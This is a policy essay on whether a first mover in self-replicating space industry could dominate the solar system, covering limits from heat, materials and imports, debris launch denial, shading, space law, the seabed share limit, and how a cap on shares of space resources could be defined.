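Waste heat makes the last years of the Mercury plan hard to believe. Armstrong and Sandberg give the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity as 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Supplying that over four years would take about 1.4 × 10²² watts, or 190 megawatts for every square metre of Mercury's surface. If the launchers wasted one-tenth as much power as they put into the rock, the ground would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin to radiate the heat away, hot enough to boil iron. If they wasted one-hundredth, the ground would still be hot enough to melt iron. The departing rock might carry away some of the heat, and many small asteroids would offer far more surface to cool than one planet. Without a remedy like these, the final stage would take much longer than four years.

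Heat would slow the race for the whole solar system, but it would do little to protect rivals on Earth, because an actor could still grow to thousands of times the size of the present world economy. When the collectors first produce as much power as humanity uses, the heat from that power, spread over Mercury, would be about a quarter of a watt per square metre, a tiny fraction of the sunlight there.

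Scarce materials would probably slow growth earlier. Smith found that boron and phosphorus, which solar cells normally need, are scarce on Mars, as is the lithium used in common batteries. That is one reason the design uses metal mirrors to concentrate sunlight onto a few receiving stations, which could use equipment from Earth. Mercury is about 70 per cent metal, but nearly all its iron is in the core, and the crust is only about 1 per cent iron. Designers can often work around such shortages, but each workaround takes time, and a self-replicating loop can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest part allows.

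Wear also slows growth. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements that would make much of their own equipment, considers a colony that has 3,000 tonnes of hardware and needs 30,000. About 5 per cent of the hardware wears out each year. If the colony makes 3,000 tonnes a year, it reaches its target in about 13 years, rather than the nine it would take without wear. If it makes 1,000 tonnes a year, it never gets there, because wear cancels out production at about 19,900 tonnes. Wear on this scale would hardly affect industry that doubled every eight months, but a factory that would otherwise take 14 years to double would only just replace itself.

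Imports could be the tightest limit. The same study describes a plant that makes 100 tonnes of equipment a year and meets local demand in full, but still needs 16 tonnes a year from Earth, in materials it cannot make and in support for its own machinery. If that 84 per cent cut in imports held as the industry grew, each tonne launched from Earth would support about six times as much output as before, which is fewer than three doublings. After that, industry in space could double only if deliveries from Earth doubled as well. Most of the growth in every timetable above depends on eliminating the remaining imports.

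### How close it is in 2026

Engineers have been designing self-replicating factories for decades but have never built one. NASA designed a lunar one in 1980, and in the same year Robert Freitas designed a 500-tonne interstellar probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit and base their own plans on a 30-gram replicator. The engineering is at a very early stage, with serious proposals differing in mass by a factor of more than ten million.

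Shubov doubts that a fully autonomous factory is near. It might need technologies that nobody can yet imagine, and might not come until after people have settled the solar system. Shubov instead proposes a factory that staff on Earth would run remotely if it were on the Moon, and that astronauts would run if it were farther away. Its most complicated parts would still come from Earth. Shubov guesses that designing the shaping and assembly system alone could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. Very capable AI might do much of that work, but it would still have to test the hardware in vacuum, dust and radiation.

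Alex Ellery, who works on self-replicating machines at Carleton University in Canada, is much more optimistic. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery calls such machines a near-term capability that could arrive before the engines for interstellar travel. Ellery also argues that AI based on large language models suits the human social world better than the physical one, because it does not learn by sensing and moving. A machine that had to mine and repair itself unattended would need AI that does, so the forecast depends on progress in robotics as well as in factory design.

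*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a likely path in stages, with early operations relying on Earth for precision components, specialised tools and spare parts, and later ones making more and more of these themselves. For most of that time the industry would grow faster with Earth's cooperation, and might not be able to grow without it. On this path the doubling time would start long and shorten as the factory made more of its own parts, so the early years of a lead would be worth less than the table suggests.

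Transport is not ready either. SpaceX's plan for landing astronauts on the Moon with its Starship rocket requires more than ten tanker flights to refuel the ship in space. When auditors reviewed the plan in March 2026, nobody had yet demonstrated the supercold propellant transfer it relies on, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*. According to the same study, robotic landers have so far delivered about one tonne at a time to Mars, while designs for human missions call for around 20. Delivering Freitas's 500 tonnes would take 25 successful landings of 20 tonnes each. A first mover today would therefore be years from starting the loop, and others could see much of its work on launch pads and in orbit during that time.

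## Whether the first mover could shut others out

If a leader in space can grow but cannot keep rivals out, those who start soon enough keep most of their share. A leader that could also keep rivals out would need a much shorter head start. It might do so by blocking launches from Earth, taking the sunlight before it reached anyone else, hiding its work until rivals could no longer catch up, or threatening them.

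### Blocking launches with debris

Nearly 15,000 tons of human-made objects orbit Earth. When two collide, the fragments can cause further collisions. If fragments build up faster than air drag removes them, the result is a runaway cascade called Kessler syndrome. *Space Sustainability* (2026) repeats a common fear that debris could make it dangerous or even impossible to reach orbit. An actor that had already left Earth could then have space to itself.

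Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much debris would hinder launches. At today's level of debris, about one launch in two million would end in a collision that destroyed the mission. After a severe accidental cascade, the note estimates an average of 0.25 such collisions per launch, so about 78 per cent of launches would get through and each success would cost about 28 per cent more.

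A rocket bound for deep space is far safer than a satellite in orbit because it crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, while the satellite stays there for years. In the severe case, a typical satellite would face mission-ending collisions at a rate of about 100 a year and so last about four days, while more than three-quarters of the rockets crossing the same region would survive.

The 78 per cent figure assumes that a cascade would make launches 500,000 times as dangerous as today, a value the author picked from an estimated range of 5,000 to 5 million. If collisions happen at random, the share of launches that survive is e^(−C), where C is the expected number of mission-ending collisions, so the odds of survival fall quickly towards the top of that range and beyond it.

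| Danger compared with today | Expected collisions per launch | Launches that get through | Launches needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.0000005 | nearly all | 1 |
| 500,000 times | 0.25 | 78 per cent | 1.3 |
| 5 million times | 2.5 | 8 per cent | 12 |
| 20 million times | 10 | 0.005 per cent | 22,000 |

The author also estimates that about a million tons of debris, in the worst distribution of sizes and altitudes, would stop launches by unshielded rockets. This is hard to reconcile with the severe case, which assumes about 2.25 million tons. The million-ton estimate probably counts every hit as fatal, whereas the author scaled up the severe case from the rate at which satellites are actually lost.

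The 28 per cent figure applies only to rockets that fly straight through the debris, not to missions that refuel in orbit, as SpaceX's Moon plan requires. At the debris density of the severe case, an unshielded ship waiting in low orbit would suffer a mission-ending collision about every half-hour on average. Rivals would have to refuel above the debris, shield their ships heavily or send much smaller loads without refuelling, so a cascade could delay them by years without stopping them from reaching deep space.

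A cascade that bad needs far more mass in orbit than there is now, but companies are planning fleets on that scale. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculates that six planned fleets may each be large enough to start a runaway cascade. The largest is Starmind, SpaceX's proposed fleet of up to a million satellites carrying AI data centres. SpaceX says each satellite would have a mass of 3,000 kilograms, so the full fleet would total 3 million tons. The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, approved the fleet on 25 November 2026, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

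The fleet is unlikely to reach full size soon. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life in orbit. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that filed a petition in the case. SpaceX has official clearance for about 145 launches a year of its Starship rocket. At 150 tons each, they would take about 140 years to lift 3 million tons.

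Debris cascades can also take decades to centuries to develop, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), while a first mover's lead might last only months. They may not grow without limit, either. In Gopalan and Honnappa's model in *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026), debris jumps to a high level and stays there, and orbit recovers only after operators cut launches well below the rate that caused the jump.

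An actor could instead fill orbit with debris on purpose, which the Forethought note describes as the more worrying possibility. The note estimates that blocking access to space this way would take tens of thousands of tons of debris, but an error in converting kilograms to tons makes that figure ten times too low. Its assumptions imply hundreds of thousands of tons. The world launched about 2,000 tons of payload in 2024.

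The author still ended less worried than the scenario suggests, mainly because of shielding. As debris increases, the number of launches needed for one success rises exponentially, but the protection needed rises only in proportion to the debris. Shields that stopped 99 per cent of dangerous hits would cut the expected collisions per launch from 100 to one, and 37 per cent of launches would survive. The International Space Station has used such shields for more than two decades. The author estimates that shielding a Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tons without fuel, would add about 10 tons, or 75 tons if the shields failed to break up the fragments.

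The plan is also a poor one for political reasons. Other countries would see the launches, and launch sites are easy to attack. The first mover would destroy its own satellites along with everyone else's and give the rest of the world a reason to unite against it. If it could defeat that coalition, it could probably have taken control on Earth without going to space first. The author thinks spreading debris from a base on the Moon would be even less practical.

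### Taking the sunlight first

Stone argues that several actors might be unable to share the Sun's energy stably. Any of them could build collectors closer to the Sun and shade those farther out. The others would have to move inward too, and the race would end only when collectors melted or could no longer shed their heat cheaply. The actor with the best design would then win, whatever shares the parties had agreed on.

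Even an actor with no wish to harm anyone gains by moving closer to the Sun. Sunlight is four times as strong at half the distance, so a collector there needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same power. Wright (2023) finds in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that the best place for a small amount of material is as close to the star as its components can survive.

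Heat limits how close to the Sun a collector can work. A thin black sheet facing the Sun settles at about 60 °C at Earth's distance and about 260 °C at Mercury's. At an eighth of Earth's distance, it is hot enough to melt aluminium. Solar cells would become unusable farther out than that. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar cells could stay cool enough to work, and leave Earth habitable, only if it were outside Earth's orbit. In one of his examples, a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance would collect 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. Solar cells outside Earth's orbit would therefore be safest for Earth, but also the easiest for collectors closer to the Sun to shade.

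To shut rivals out by blocking their sunlight, a first mover would need a nearly complete Dyson swarm. Shading a single rival would work poorly. Seen from Earth's distance, the Sun is half a degree wide, and a shade has to cover that whole disc to block the light completely. Objects closer to the Sun also orbit faster, so a shade would soon drift out of line. An inner swarm in scattered orbits that catches 1 per cent of the Sun's light takes, on average, 1 per cent from everyone behind it. As the swarm grows, its collectors increasingly shade one another. By Wright's formula, a swarm with as much collecting area as a complete sphere would catch 63 per cent of the light, and one with twice as much would catch 86 per cent.

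The shaded actors would still receive heat, because a swarm has to radiate away whatever energy it does not send elsewhere. That heat would be almost useless right behind the swarm, since an engine needs a difference in temperature. An ideal engine four times farther out could turn half of the heat into work, but it would need 16 times the area.

It is unclear whether shading would break up an agreement. The victims would notice at once that their power was falling, and could retaliate by shading the offender or attacking its thin collectors. Nobody seems to have modelled whether that threat would be enough to deter shading.

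### Building without being noticed

Rivals can respond to a swarm only if they notice it. Stone thinks a disguised swarm probably wouldn't succeed but could, because telescopes on Earth struggle to find small, dark objects far away and collectors beside an asteroid mine would look like the mine's power supply.

One critic replied that developing the missing technology quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. The heat from the collectors would also make concealment harder. At Earth's distance from the Sun and 20 per cent efficiency, collectors that supplied as much power as humanity uses today would give off about as much heat as an asteroid 300 kilometres across. Astronomers would be very unlikely to miss a single object like that, though heat from millions of small, scattered collectors would be harder to detect.

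An actor may not need to hide for long. To end up with 90 per cent of the resources against one equal rival, it needs a lead of 3.2 doubling times. That is about 25 months if industry doubles every eight months, and just over three months if it doubles every month. The rival's preparation time counts towards the lead, so if industry doubled every month, a country that noticed after a month but needed three more to launch would be too late to prevent this outcome.

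A project's purpose may be the hardest thing to detect, even when everyone can see the work. SpaceX gives the area of each Starmind satellite as 800 square metres, or 800 square kilometres for the full fleet. If all of that area were solar panels, it would generate about 1 per cent of the power humanity uses. SpaceX applied for its licence openly, and nothing suggests that it plans to exclude anyone, but a project that did plan to could look much the same in its first years.

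### Force, and acting while the leader is weak

An actor with even a thousandth of a full Dyson swarm could threaten everyone else. Stone expects an actor with a fivefold advantage over its nearest rival to be able to destroy that rival, though he says it is unclear exactly how. Energy alone might not be decisive, and he says he would still fear a far more intelligent AI on Earth even if he controlled a swarm.

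The leader could also block launches by force instead of with debris. The debris note does not examine attacks on launch sites or weapons that shoot down rockets as they climb, but it says such methods could be far more effective than debris. Rivals on Earth would be especially exposed if the leader controlled the space just above them.

But the leader has to survive a long period of weakness. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan, it would have about a tenth of humanity's present power in year ten, pass it in year eleven, and have more than 30 times as much by year fifteen. If industry doubled every month instead, the leader would grow from one square kilometre of collectors near Mercury to humanity's present power in about 13 months.

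Davidson's essay for Forethought on outgrowing the world sets aside military intervention, but rivals who understood these figures would have strong reason to intervene before the leader passed them. A few spacecraft able to damage or delay the leader's first factory might be enough, even if the rivals had no self-sustaining industry of their own. Destroying an unstaffed mine would kill nobody, so it might be less likely to start a war than attacking a city. Rivals could also sanction or threaten the leader on Earth if its citizens and government remained there.

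The same incentive could make a crisis worse. Rivals would have to strike while the leader's project still looked like an ordinary mine, and they could misjudge its purpose. A leader that expected an attack would have more reason to hurry, hide or arm its machines. If the leader had nuclear weapons, its rivals might not dare to act. Early intervention makes a first mover less likely to exclude everyone else, but it is a dangerous substitute for an agreed limit.

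### When a cap would have to take effect

Debris looks like a weak way to shut others out, and it does not determine how early a cap is needed. An early ban on creating debris is still worthwhile, because inspectors would depend on satellites that debris would destroy. Whether the leader could shut others out by blocking their sunlight is unresolved, but shading becomes serious only late in construction. In the Mercury plan, the swarm catches a tenth of the Sun's light only a little over two years before it is complete. By then nobody on Earth could make the leader obey a rule, so the parties would have to settle who may build closer to the Sun long before shading did any harm.

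The deadline for enforcing a cap is the last moment when the other actors together could still stop the leader by force. That might be ten years after the first factory starts work, or about one year if industry doubles every month, and nobody yet knows which is closer. The leader could conceal its activity for part of that time, and the others would need time to prepare a response. A cap that took effect only when one actor's share had visibly passed the limit would probably come too late. It would have to apply from the launch of the first machinery that can build more of itself in space, when the actor's share of space resources was still close to zero.

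## What space law allows today, and the limits on shares that law already contains

To enforce a cap from the first launch of self-expanding machinery, a government would need the power to stop that launch. Space law already gives governments this power by making each state responsible for what its companies do in space. But no treaty or national space law requires a government to refuse a launch because the applicant would end up with too large a share of space resources. The closest existing limit on shares applies to the deep seabed, and there is no sign that it has ever stopped anyone.

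### The Outer Space Treaty

More than 110 countries, including all the major space powers, belong to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article I lets every state explore and use outer space "on a basis of equality", with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars states from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out, and it must give private firms "authorization and continuing supervision". A state that had signed a power cap therefore could not excuse a breach by blaming a company. National law has more gaps than this duty suggests. US agencies have long licensed launches and radio use, but in 2025 none had clear authority over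 mining in space. A presidential order that August told the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorizing such activities.

Under Article VIII, sending an object into space does not change who owns it, and the same rule covers objects built on a celestial body. Collectors made on Mercury would belong to their builder, even if a court decided that nobody owned the planet's rock.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives states equal legal freedom to use space, but the treaty sets no maximum on what each can build, so one state could build ten collectors while another builds ten million. Article IX requires a state to consult others before it does anything likely to interfere harmfully with their activities, but the state can go ahead after consulting. The treaty has no court of its own, and any member can leave on one year's notice. If industry doubled every month, it would grow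 about 4,000-fold during the notice period.

### Who owns rock and sunlight

Article II clearly stops a state from annexing the Moon. Lawyers disagree about whether it also stops anyone from digging up part of the Moon and selling it.

Those who think mining is lawful rely on the freedom of use in Article I. They compare space to the high seas, where no state owns the water but a crew owns the fish it lands. Practice also supports them, since the United States and the Soviet Union both treated the Moon rocks they brought home as their own property. Opponents reply that Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use", and that a state cannot give a company a title it could not hold itself. The fishing comparison is also weakened by the fact that fish stocks can replenish while mined rock cannot, and that governments sharing a fishery often set quotas.

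The dispute matters much more at large scales. Taking ten tonnes from a large asteroid leaves it largely intact, but a firm that uses up the whole asteroid has in practice appropriated it, even if it never claimed to own it. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would use up most of a planet. The two sides have not agreed on a threshold at which extraction becomes appropriation.

Several countries allow their companies to own resources they recover in space. Under a US law of 2015, a citizen who recovers a space resource may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, subject to the country's international obligations. The law defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", including water and minerals. In the same law, Congress disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) passed similar laws, and Russia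 has criticised this national approach. Luxembourg's law is open to any company with its registered office there, whoever owns it, so a firm that disliked one government's conditions could seek permission from another. None of the four laws limits how much one holder may take.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020, also affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords are not legally binding. About 60 countries had signed them by the start of 2026, though not China or Russia. Signatories accept temporary "safety zones" around operations on the Moon and elsewhere, inside which others should coordinate before acting. The size of a zone depends on the operation, so the zone around a self-expanding mine could grow with it.

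The Moon Agreement (1979) is much stricter. It covers the Moon and every other body in the solar system except Earth, and bars anyone from owning "natural resources in place". Its parties promised to set up an international regime for mining, with equitable sharing of the benefits, once mining was about to become feasible. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and only 17 parties remained after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. Even this agreement does not limit the size of holdings, so in principle one miner could hold every site if it shared the proceeds.

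Sunlight has caused much less argument, and satellites have collected it since 1958 without objection. The US definition of a space resource may or may not include light, and the Moon Agreement's "resources in place" hardly fits it. The better legal case against a huge swarm of collectors would concern the room it takes up. If one actor's collectors left no safe orbits for anyone else's, that actor would arguably have appropriated a region of space by occupying it. A weaker version of this question came up in 1976, when a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of high orbit above their territory. Other states rejected the claim, largely because of Article II. A state therefore cannot gain ownership of an orbit by claiming it, but nobody has tested whether it may place so many collectors there that no one else can use the orbit safely.

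Domestic competition law addresses private dominance, but US antitrust law sets no ceiling on market share, and a firm may lawfully keep a monopoly that it won with a better product. Competition law also does little to restrain the government that enforces it. An American company that mined half the asteroid belt with its government's permission would not break any rule about size.

### The talks at the United Nations

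The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group on space resources. In April 2026 its chair, Steven Freeland, reported that the group was going through a draft set of "initial recommended principles" line by line, according to the transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Freeland and his deputy were to circulate a consolidated version by early September. The group planned up to six more meetings from 24 September and aimed to reach consensus by 2027.

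Recommended principles would not bind anyone, and the delegates were still far from agreeing on them. The July 2025 version, *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), has even the word "responsible", before "stewardship", in square brackets, which negotiators use for unsettled wording. According to the United Nations transcript of the 2026 session, one delegation, apparently that of the United States, said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues.

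The parent committee had similar trouble at its 2026 session. According to the Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, the committee failed to agree on alternative wording because China and several other delegations wanted to keep explicit references to developing countries. The committee decides by consensus, so a single state that expected to be the first mover could block a cap there. A cap would probably have to start as a separate treaty among the few countries able to build industry in space.

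### What companies are building

Space mining has barely begun. AstroForge, a Californian company, launched a small probe towards an asteroid in February 2025 and lost contact with it soon afterwards. Interlune, another American company, plans to collect helium-3 on the Moon, and in 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of it.

Companies are moving much faster on orbital data centres, which run AI chips on solar power. Starcloud, an American start-up, put a powerful Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. SpaceX's Starmind is by far the largest project to win approval. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that its satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. In its application, which the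 FCC (2026) quoted when it asked for public comments, SpaceX called the fleet a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". This is the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's category for a civilisation that uses the whole output of its star. In a March filing, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company answered objectors by pointing to surging demand for AI computing.

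The full fleet would turn less than a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output into electricity, but it would give one company nearly all the power collected in space unless rivals built on a similar scale. SpaceX already operated roughly two-thirds of the world's working satellites at the start of 2026.

The FCC's conditions push SpaceX to build quickly. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* lists the deadlines, which exist to stop companies from holding unused radio frequencies that others want. The table adds the launch rate each deadline would require if SpaceX met every deadline exactly and each Starship carried 50 satellites.

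| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Launches a year since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | none |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | about 2,700 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

The last figure is about 35 times the number of Starship launches that SpaceX has clearance for, so the company will probably miss some of the deadlines. Slow builders may lose the right to satellites they have not launched, but the rule does not limit fast builders.

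The FCC can approve a satellite fleet in stages. In January 2026 it raised the number of second-generation Starlink internet satellites that SpaceX may launch from 7,500 to 15,000 and deferred a decision on the rest. But it approved all one million Starmind satellites at once. It also ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, and the long-run balance of power between countries is even further from its usual work.

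The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies, five of them American, with plans for orbital data centres. By late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application. In December 2025 a Chinese institute filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that registers satellites' frequencies and orbits. None of these filings mentions self-replicating machines, but they show what a government now checks before it lets a company put large amounts of solar power into space.

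### The seabed rule

Outside national waters, the minerals on the ocean floor are "the common heritage of mankind" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or *UNCLOS* (1982). The Moon Agreement uses the same phrase. An intergovernmental body in Jamaica, the International Seabed Authority, decides who may explore and mine there. Annex III, Article 6 of the Convention contains the clearest example in international law of a limit on one country's share of a commons. It applies to polymetallic nodules, which are lumps rich in manganese, nickel and cobalt. The Authority should normally turn down a new site if the country that applies for it, or sponsors the company applying, already holds too much by either of two tests:

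- Its sites near the new one, together with the new one, would cover more than 30 per cent of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres.
- Its sites together make up 2 per cent of all the international seabed that is open to miners.

The 2 per cent limit is much looser than it looks. The international seabed covers roughly 195 million square kilometres, so 2 per cent is about 3.9 million. A nodule exploration contract covers at most 75,000 square kilometres, so one country could hold about 50 of them. The richest known nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, covers only about 4.5 million. A small share of a huge and mostly worthless area can therefore be a large share of the part that anyone wants, and the same would be true of a limit on shares of the solar system. The 30 per cent test works better because it applies to one local area at a time, which would hold a country to roughly a third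 of the rich field.

The Authority can waive both tests if it decides that the country would not "monopolize" seabed mining or shut others out, but no regulation defines a monopoly.

The *1994 Agreement on Part XI*, which changed the Convention's mining rules to gain the support of industrial countries, kept both percentages. It removed only paragraph 5 of Article 6, on choosing between competing applicants, and the separate limits on seabed metal production. But it made approval the default. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends a project, the Council of 36 countries can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every voting group. One group consists of four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, so if all four vote, any two of them can block a rejection. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the project goes ahead.

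By 2014 nobody had used the percentage tests, as the Authority's secretariat acknowledged in *Monopolization of activities in the Area* (2014). One reason was that an earlier scheme had allowed only one contract for each of the first investors. Another was that coastal states had not finished fixing the outer limits of their own seabed, so nobody could calculate 2 per cent of the remainder. The Authority's regulations also count only sites where a country has the right to mine. So far the Authority has granted rights only to explore, and in July 2026 it again put off finishing its rules for mining, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Under the regulations' wording, the tests therefore count none of the sites that countries hold today.

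For other minerals, the expert commission dropped the percentage limits, which made no scientific sense for them. In 2008 it proposed adding up the areas of all applicants under common control. A power cap would have to count an actor's holdings in much the same way. The International Seabed Authority's Council could not agree on the proposal. In 2010 it settled for the vague test of whether a project would monopolise mining, and in July 2014 it added the same test to the nodule rules (International Seabed Authority Council, 2014).

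The members also do not agree on how to decide who controls a company. The secretariat's *Issues related to the sponsorship by States of contracts for exploration* (2015) reports the expert commission's view that registration in a country, plus that country's sponsorship, appeared to be enough to establish its control. A parent company could then spread its sites over several small sponsoring countries without approaching any country's limit. According to *Study on the interpretation and application of the concept of “effective control”* (2024), discussions since 2014 had produced no definite conclusion. In July 2026 the Netherlands and Canada were still explaining a draft standard. Their *Introductory note to the Standard on Effective Control* (2026) favours a "factual approach" that looks at whose instructions the company actually follows.

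The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has tried to bypass the Authority. It has explored the seabed through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and in 2025 it applied for US permits covering many of the same areas. The United States never joined the Convention, partly because of its seabed rules, and has had its own licensing law since 1980 (Greenberg Traurig, *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*). The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was keeping to its contracts, and in June 2026 two subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The company said in November that the US agency that issues the permits should decide by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A share limit in space would face the same problem if a country able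 to launch rockets did not join.

### Positions in geostationary orbit

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day and so stays over one spot. Neighbouring satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other, which makes good positions scarce. For most frequencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives priority to whoever files first. Developing countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could afford a satellite, so in 1988 an ITU conference reserved at least one position for every member. Each reservation comes with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and covers the country's own territory. A country keeps its reservation even if it never launches a satellite.

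This arrangement guarantees every country a minimum share but doesn't cap what any country can hold, so a rich country can have its reserved position and dozens of others outside the plan. The minimum is still valuable because it protects late starters without anyone having to prove that a leader has grown too large. It is also easy to measure, since any competent engineer can check a satellite's position and frequency from the ground.

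Countries have tested the wider system several times. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions, far more than it could use, and planned to lease them out. Intelsat objected, and Tonga cut its request to six. A few years later an Indonesian operator put a satellite in a position that Tonga regarded as its own, and the two negotiated a settlement. Filing remains cheap, and in 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in lower orbits. The ITU has responded with deadlines like those the FCC gave Starmind, and it can cancel the registration of satellites that are never launched.

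The ITU cannot fine anyone or move a satellite. Its main sanction is that an unregistered satellite has no right to protection from interference. This works fairly well because interference usually harms both sides, so an operator that squeezes in next to a neighbour risks ruining its own signal. Sunlight collection has no similar deterrent. A collector loses nothing by shading another, and an actor that builds ten times its share faces no automatic penalty.

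## How a cap on shares of space resources could be written

A percentage cap means little until its drafters define what counts toward a share and what total the share is measured against. Depending on those choices, a 20 per cent cap in space could be as loose as the 2 per cent limit for the seabed.

### What to count

Mass is a poor unit for a cap. The Sun has 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, according to Stone's *3 Stages of Competition for the Long Term Future*. If the total included the Sun, a cap of one fifth would be about 150 times the mass of all the planets together, so one actor could own every planet and asteroid and stay far below it. Leaving out the Sun and the giant planets does not help much. Venus has more than four-fifths of the combined mass of Mercury, Venus, Mars, the Moon and the asteroid belt, and its surface is hot enough to melt lead. An actor could take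 everything else on that list and hold less than 18 per cent of the combined mass. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would need only half of Mercury, less than 3 per cent of that combined mass, to catch all the Sun's light.

Separate limits for each body would close that gap, much as the seabed rule's local test does. An actor that could take only 20 per cent of Mercury could not turn the whole planet into collectors. But astronomers know of more than a million asteroids, so drafters would probably have to treat the belt as a single body.

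Energy is a better unit, because most of the growth would run on sunlight. Drafters would still have to choose between capping the light a collector intercepts and capping the electricity it delivers. Suppose there are 100 units of sunlight, and one actor's collectors convert 60 per cent of what they catch while another's convert 20 per cent. A cap of 20 units of light would give the first actor 12 units of electricity and the second 4. A cap of 12 units of electricity would let the second actor intercept 60 units of light, leaving 40 for everyone else. Capping intercepted light protects other people's supply, and inspectors could estimate the amount from each collector's size, angle and position. They would need more than its area, since a square kilometre at Mercury's distance from the Sun catches nearly seven times as much light as one at Earth's. Counting orbits would be even less accurate,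 because an orbit might hold anything from a camera to a mirror hundreds of kilometres wide.

A cap on light alone would miss some sources of power. An actor could control Jupiter's hydrogen, which could fuel fusion reactors, without building any light collectors. A workable rule might therefore set separate caps on shares of light and matter, and treat exceeding either one as a breach.

An interstellar cap would most naturally count star systems, but limiting each actor to a number of systems would treat very different stars as equal. Sirius has about 17 times the mass of Proxima Centauri and gives off more than 10,000 times as much light, but it will burn out in less than a billion years, while Proxima will shine for trillions. An actor interested in the next million years would choose stars like Sirius, and one interested in the very long run might prefer a large number of dim ones.

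### Against what total

Suppose humanity uses 100 units of power on Earth, an actor A uses 10 of them, and another 1,000 units are within reach in space. A 20 per cent limit could apply to A's share of everything reachable in space, its share of what people have claimed there so far, or its share of all power in use on Earth and in space. The limit could instead be a fixed 20 units, which is 20 per cent of what humanity uses when the treaty begins.

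| Holdings in space | Share of everything reachable | Share of what people have claimed | Fixed limit of 20 units | Share of Earth and space together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 10, others none | 1% | 100% | within it | 18% |
| A has 150, others 50 | 15% | 75% | far over it | 53% |
| A has 150, others 600 | 15% | 20% | far over it | 19% |

Under the reachable total, A complies in all three cases, including the second, where it has three times as much in space as everyone else combined. The real disparity would be far larger, since a fifth of the Sun's output is almost four trillion times what humanity uses today. In the Mercury plan, the builder would reach that limit only about a year and a half before finishing the swarm, long after anyone could force it to stop. This kind of cap would prevent one actor from ending up with everything, but it would have no effect while the balance of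 power is still undecided.

Counting only what people have claimed causes the opposite problem. The first collector to reach space would give its owner 100 per cent, so nobody could lawfully go first. More generally, a 20 per cent cap lets A hold at most a quarter of what all the others hold together. With four actors in space, at least one must have 25 per cent or more, so the rule would forbid large-scale industry there until five independent actors took part. Exactly five would have to stay equal, and any one of them could stop the rest from growing by refusing to grow itself. Rivals could also push a law-abiding actor into breach. If A had 20 units out of 100 and a competitor scrapped 30 of its own, A's share would rise to 29 per cent.

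A cap set at a fixed amount is easy to check because inspectors don't need to know anyone else's holdings. But it goes out of date quickly in an economy that doubles every few months, and each increase would require a new negotiation.

Adding Earth and space together solves the problem of the first arrival, because everyone's power on Earth is already in the total. If humanity uses T watts on Earth and an actor uses e of them, and nobody else has gone to space, the most the actor can collect there under a 20 per cent limit is

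X = (0.2T − e) / 0.8

With T at 2 × 10¹³ watts, an actor that uses a tenth of the world's energy could collect 2.5 × 10¹² watts in space. That would need about 9,200 square kilometres of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly the area of Cyprus and more than ten times the area of SpaceX's full Starmind fleet. An actor already at 20 per cent on Earth could not collect any energy in space until others did. China uses more than a quarter of the world's energy and would exceed the limit as soon as it took effect, so its government would demand a higher limit or a different measure.

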